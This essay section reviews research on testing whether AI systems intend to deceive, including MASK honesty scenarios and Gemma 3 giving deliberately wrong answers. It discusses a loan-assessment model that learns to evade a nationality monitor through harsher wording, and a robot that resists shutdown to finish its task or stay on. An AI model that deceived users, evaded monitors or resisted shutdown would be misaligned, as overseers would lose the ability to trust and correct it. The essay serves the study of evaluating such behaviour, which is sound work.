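### Does the model believe the story?

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why it is hard to find a language model that we can confidently say intended to deceive. We usually infer someone's goals from their actions and beliefs, or their beliefs from their actions and goals. We can at least assume that animals want things like food and safety, but we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals of language models.

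A model may also treat the test as fiction. One prompt in MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent answering the President's questions about a possible security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that the documents are safe, but it also describes its ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believes it is talking to the President. If we added to the prompt that the President was already sure the documents were safe, and the answer changed, we might learn only what the character intended.

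Other prompts seem to change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. After the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always dropped its claims when they told it to stop roleplaying and asked it about itself. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case it wasn't lying when it called itself Qwen. So we can't assume that a model's beliefs stay the same when we add a guarantee.

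A model's explanation of a wrong answer sometimes rules out the obvious motive, which is to mislead the user. In another scenario, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, but then frequently explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. That explanation would have defeated any attempt to make the user believe the wrong answer. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model was looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction to give a letter.

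### Habit or strategy

Smith and colleagues also distinguish strategic deception from behaviour that merely has misleading effects. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it whines just the same, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

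To test whether the dog whines strategically or from habit, we would have to guarantee the owner's false belief while keeping the door shut. A strategic dog that knew its owner was already convinced could stop whining and wait, while a dog acting from habit would continue. Guaranteeing access to the garden wouldn't separate the two explanations, because neither gives the dog a reason to whine when the door is already open.

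A language model trained to assess loan applications raises the same problem. It writes a summary of each application, and a second copy makes the decision from the summary. Training rewards the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor does not penalise. Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether the model plans to conceal something or has simply learned a habit of harsh wording.

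If we switched off the monitor after training without telling the model, it would presumably write the same summaries, and we would conclude from the test that it had no intention to evade the monitor. If we had switched off the monitor during training, the model might have learned to mention nationality openly. As with CoinRun, the result depends on when we intervene. A company that trained a model like this could cite the first result in its defence, so a regulator would want to see what happens when the monitor is off during training.

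### A robot that resists being switched off

An agent that resists shutdown may want to keep running, or it may only want to finish its task. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. They don't give numbers, so suppose that resisting reduces the robot's utility by 1, and that it gets no coffee once it is off unless we guarantee the coffee.

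| What the robot values | Resisting | Complying with the coffee guaranteed | Complying with staying on guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee (10) | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| staying on (10) | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| both (10 each) | 19 | 10 | 20 |

If we guarantee that the robot stays on, all three robots stop resisting, so we can't tell them apart. If we guarantee the coffee instead, the robot that wants only coffee lets us switch it off, and the other two still resist. We can't tell those two apart, but staying on was reason enough for both of them to resist.

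The robot might also have misunderstood its orders and thought that fetching the coffee took priority over letting itself be switched off. The obvious test is to make the order to comply clearer. If the robot then complied, we would know that it obeys a clear order, but not why it resisted before. Suppose that obeying a clear order is worth 15 to it. Even the robot that resisted only to stay on would now comply, since 15 is more than 9. To find out whether it wanted to stay on, we would still have to guarantee the coffee and leave the order as it was.

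### One record of behaviour, two agents

Watching a system for a long time, without running experiments, may not let us predict how it would react to a guarantee. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show why such predictions can fail even when the system has a known goal and has learned exactly what its actions do in its usual environment.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the result also depends on the patient's blood pressure. They describe two causal models that fit all the observations. They then suppose that every patient also takes a drug that sets blood pressure to the good level. Their equations then give the following chances of a good result.

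| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Patients on the drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Patients on the drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI that relies on the first model behaves the same as one that relies on the second until the drug arrives. The first AI then keeps using treatment 1, while the second switches to treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues also work out when such predictions are possible. Only 40% of ordinary patients have good blood pressure, so we know little about how the other 60% would respond on the drug. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of that 60% and treatment 0 works for all of them. Treatment 1 then succeeds in 40% of all patients and treatment 0 in 80%, so we can't rule out a switch. If nearly all patients had good blood pressure without the drug, the unknown responses would affect these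 success rates less.

The behavioural test avoids this limit by carrying out the intervention instead of predicting its result. But the example also shows how easily we can carry out the wrong intervention. Neither treatment affects blood pressure in either model, so the AI can't have chosen treatment 1 to influence it. Yet if we gave everyone the drug and saw the AI switch treatments, we might conclude that it had chosen treatment 1 for that reason.

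The mistake is to set blood pressure to the same value for everyone. The guarantee test fixes each patient's blood pressure at the value it would have under treatment 1. Here the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, so fixing it this way would change nothing and the AI would behave as before. Applying the test correctly requires knowing what each patient's blood pressure would have been under treatment 1, which an outside observer often can't know.

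### Why people smoke

Compagno and Zennaro look for intentions in data without using the agent's utilities. Their *structural final model* joins two copies of a causal model that share the same outside factors. One copy describes what would have happened without the agent, and the other describes what did happen. The agent's action $X^\star$ in the second copy depends on the value of its goal $Y$ in the first:

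$$X^\star=f(Y)$$

The goal is the effect that changes the action when we intervene on it, as in the earlier example of people who smoke for pleasure. In a simulation of that example, the agent smokes when its pleasure would otherwise exceed a threshold, which by the equations happens about 60% of the time. Removing the lung damage doesn't change whether the agent smokes, but setting the pleasure to zero stops it smoking, so pleasure is the goal.

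They can also detect that an agent is present. If the weather and the heater both affect a house's temperature but not each other, heater use should be statistically independent of the weather. If somebody turns on the heater when the room would otherwise be cold, heater use depends on the weather, and that dependence shows up in the data.

But an action can respond to a variable without promoting it. The agent in the heating simulation turns the heater on if the room would have been cold without its intervention, and off otherwise. So on a cold day when the heater would have come on by itself, the agent turns it off and the room gets cold. Good weather and the heater coming on by itself each have a probability of one half, so the room is warm three quarters of the time with or without the agent. The method correctly detects that the agent responds to temperature, but this doesn't show that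 the agent succeeds in heating the room, or even that its rule is a sensible way to try.

The method assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure, that outside factors stay roughly constant while it acts, and that it has a single goal variable. The last assumption excludes many of the earlier counterexamples by definition instead of solving them. Louis, for example, would still plant his bomb if just one of his targets, Rufus or Sibella, were sure to survive, or sure to die anyway, so changing one death at a time wouldn't reveal either goal. Compagno and Zennaro mention testing every combination of effects but note that this doesn't scale. They leave agents with several goals to future work.

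Kamm's party host is a harder case for the method. She would cancel the party if her guests would not feel indebted or if it would be no fun, so the method would identify both the indebtedness and the fun as goals. It can't show that she gives the party for the fun and merely relies on the indebtedness. The method also gives the wrong result for the broken fence, since the robot's choice of task depends on whether the fence is broken.

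It is also hard to test whether an agent wants something as a means or as an end. Compagno and Zennaro prove their result for simple forks, in which an action has separate effects, like the smoker's pleasure and lung damage. But in Bob's insurance fraud, the fire causes the payment, so guaranteeing either one would stop him from setting the fire. To find out whether he cares about the fire only because of the money, we would have to hold the payment constant while varying whether the garage burns.

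Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge that overdetermination also sets a limit, because an agent that does exactly what the system would have done without it leaves no trace in the data. They compare this to an old philosophical puzzle about the difference between an anaesthetised arm falling and somebody lowering an arm at the same speed. The person lowering the arm may have a reason, but the movement would not reveal it.
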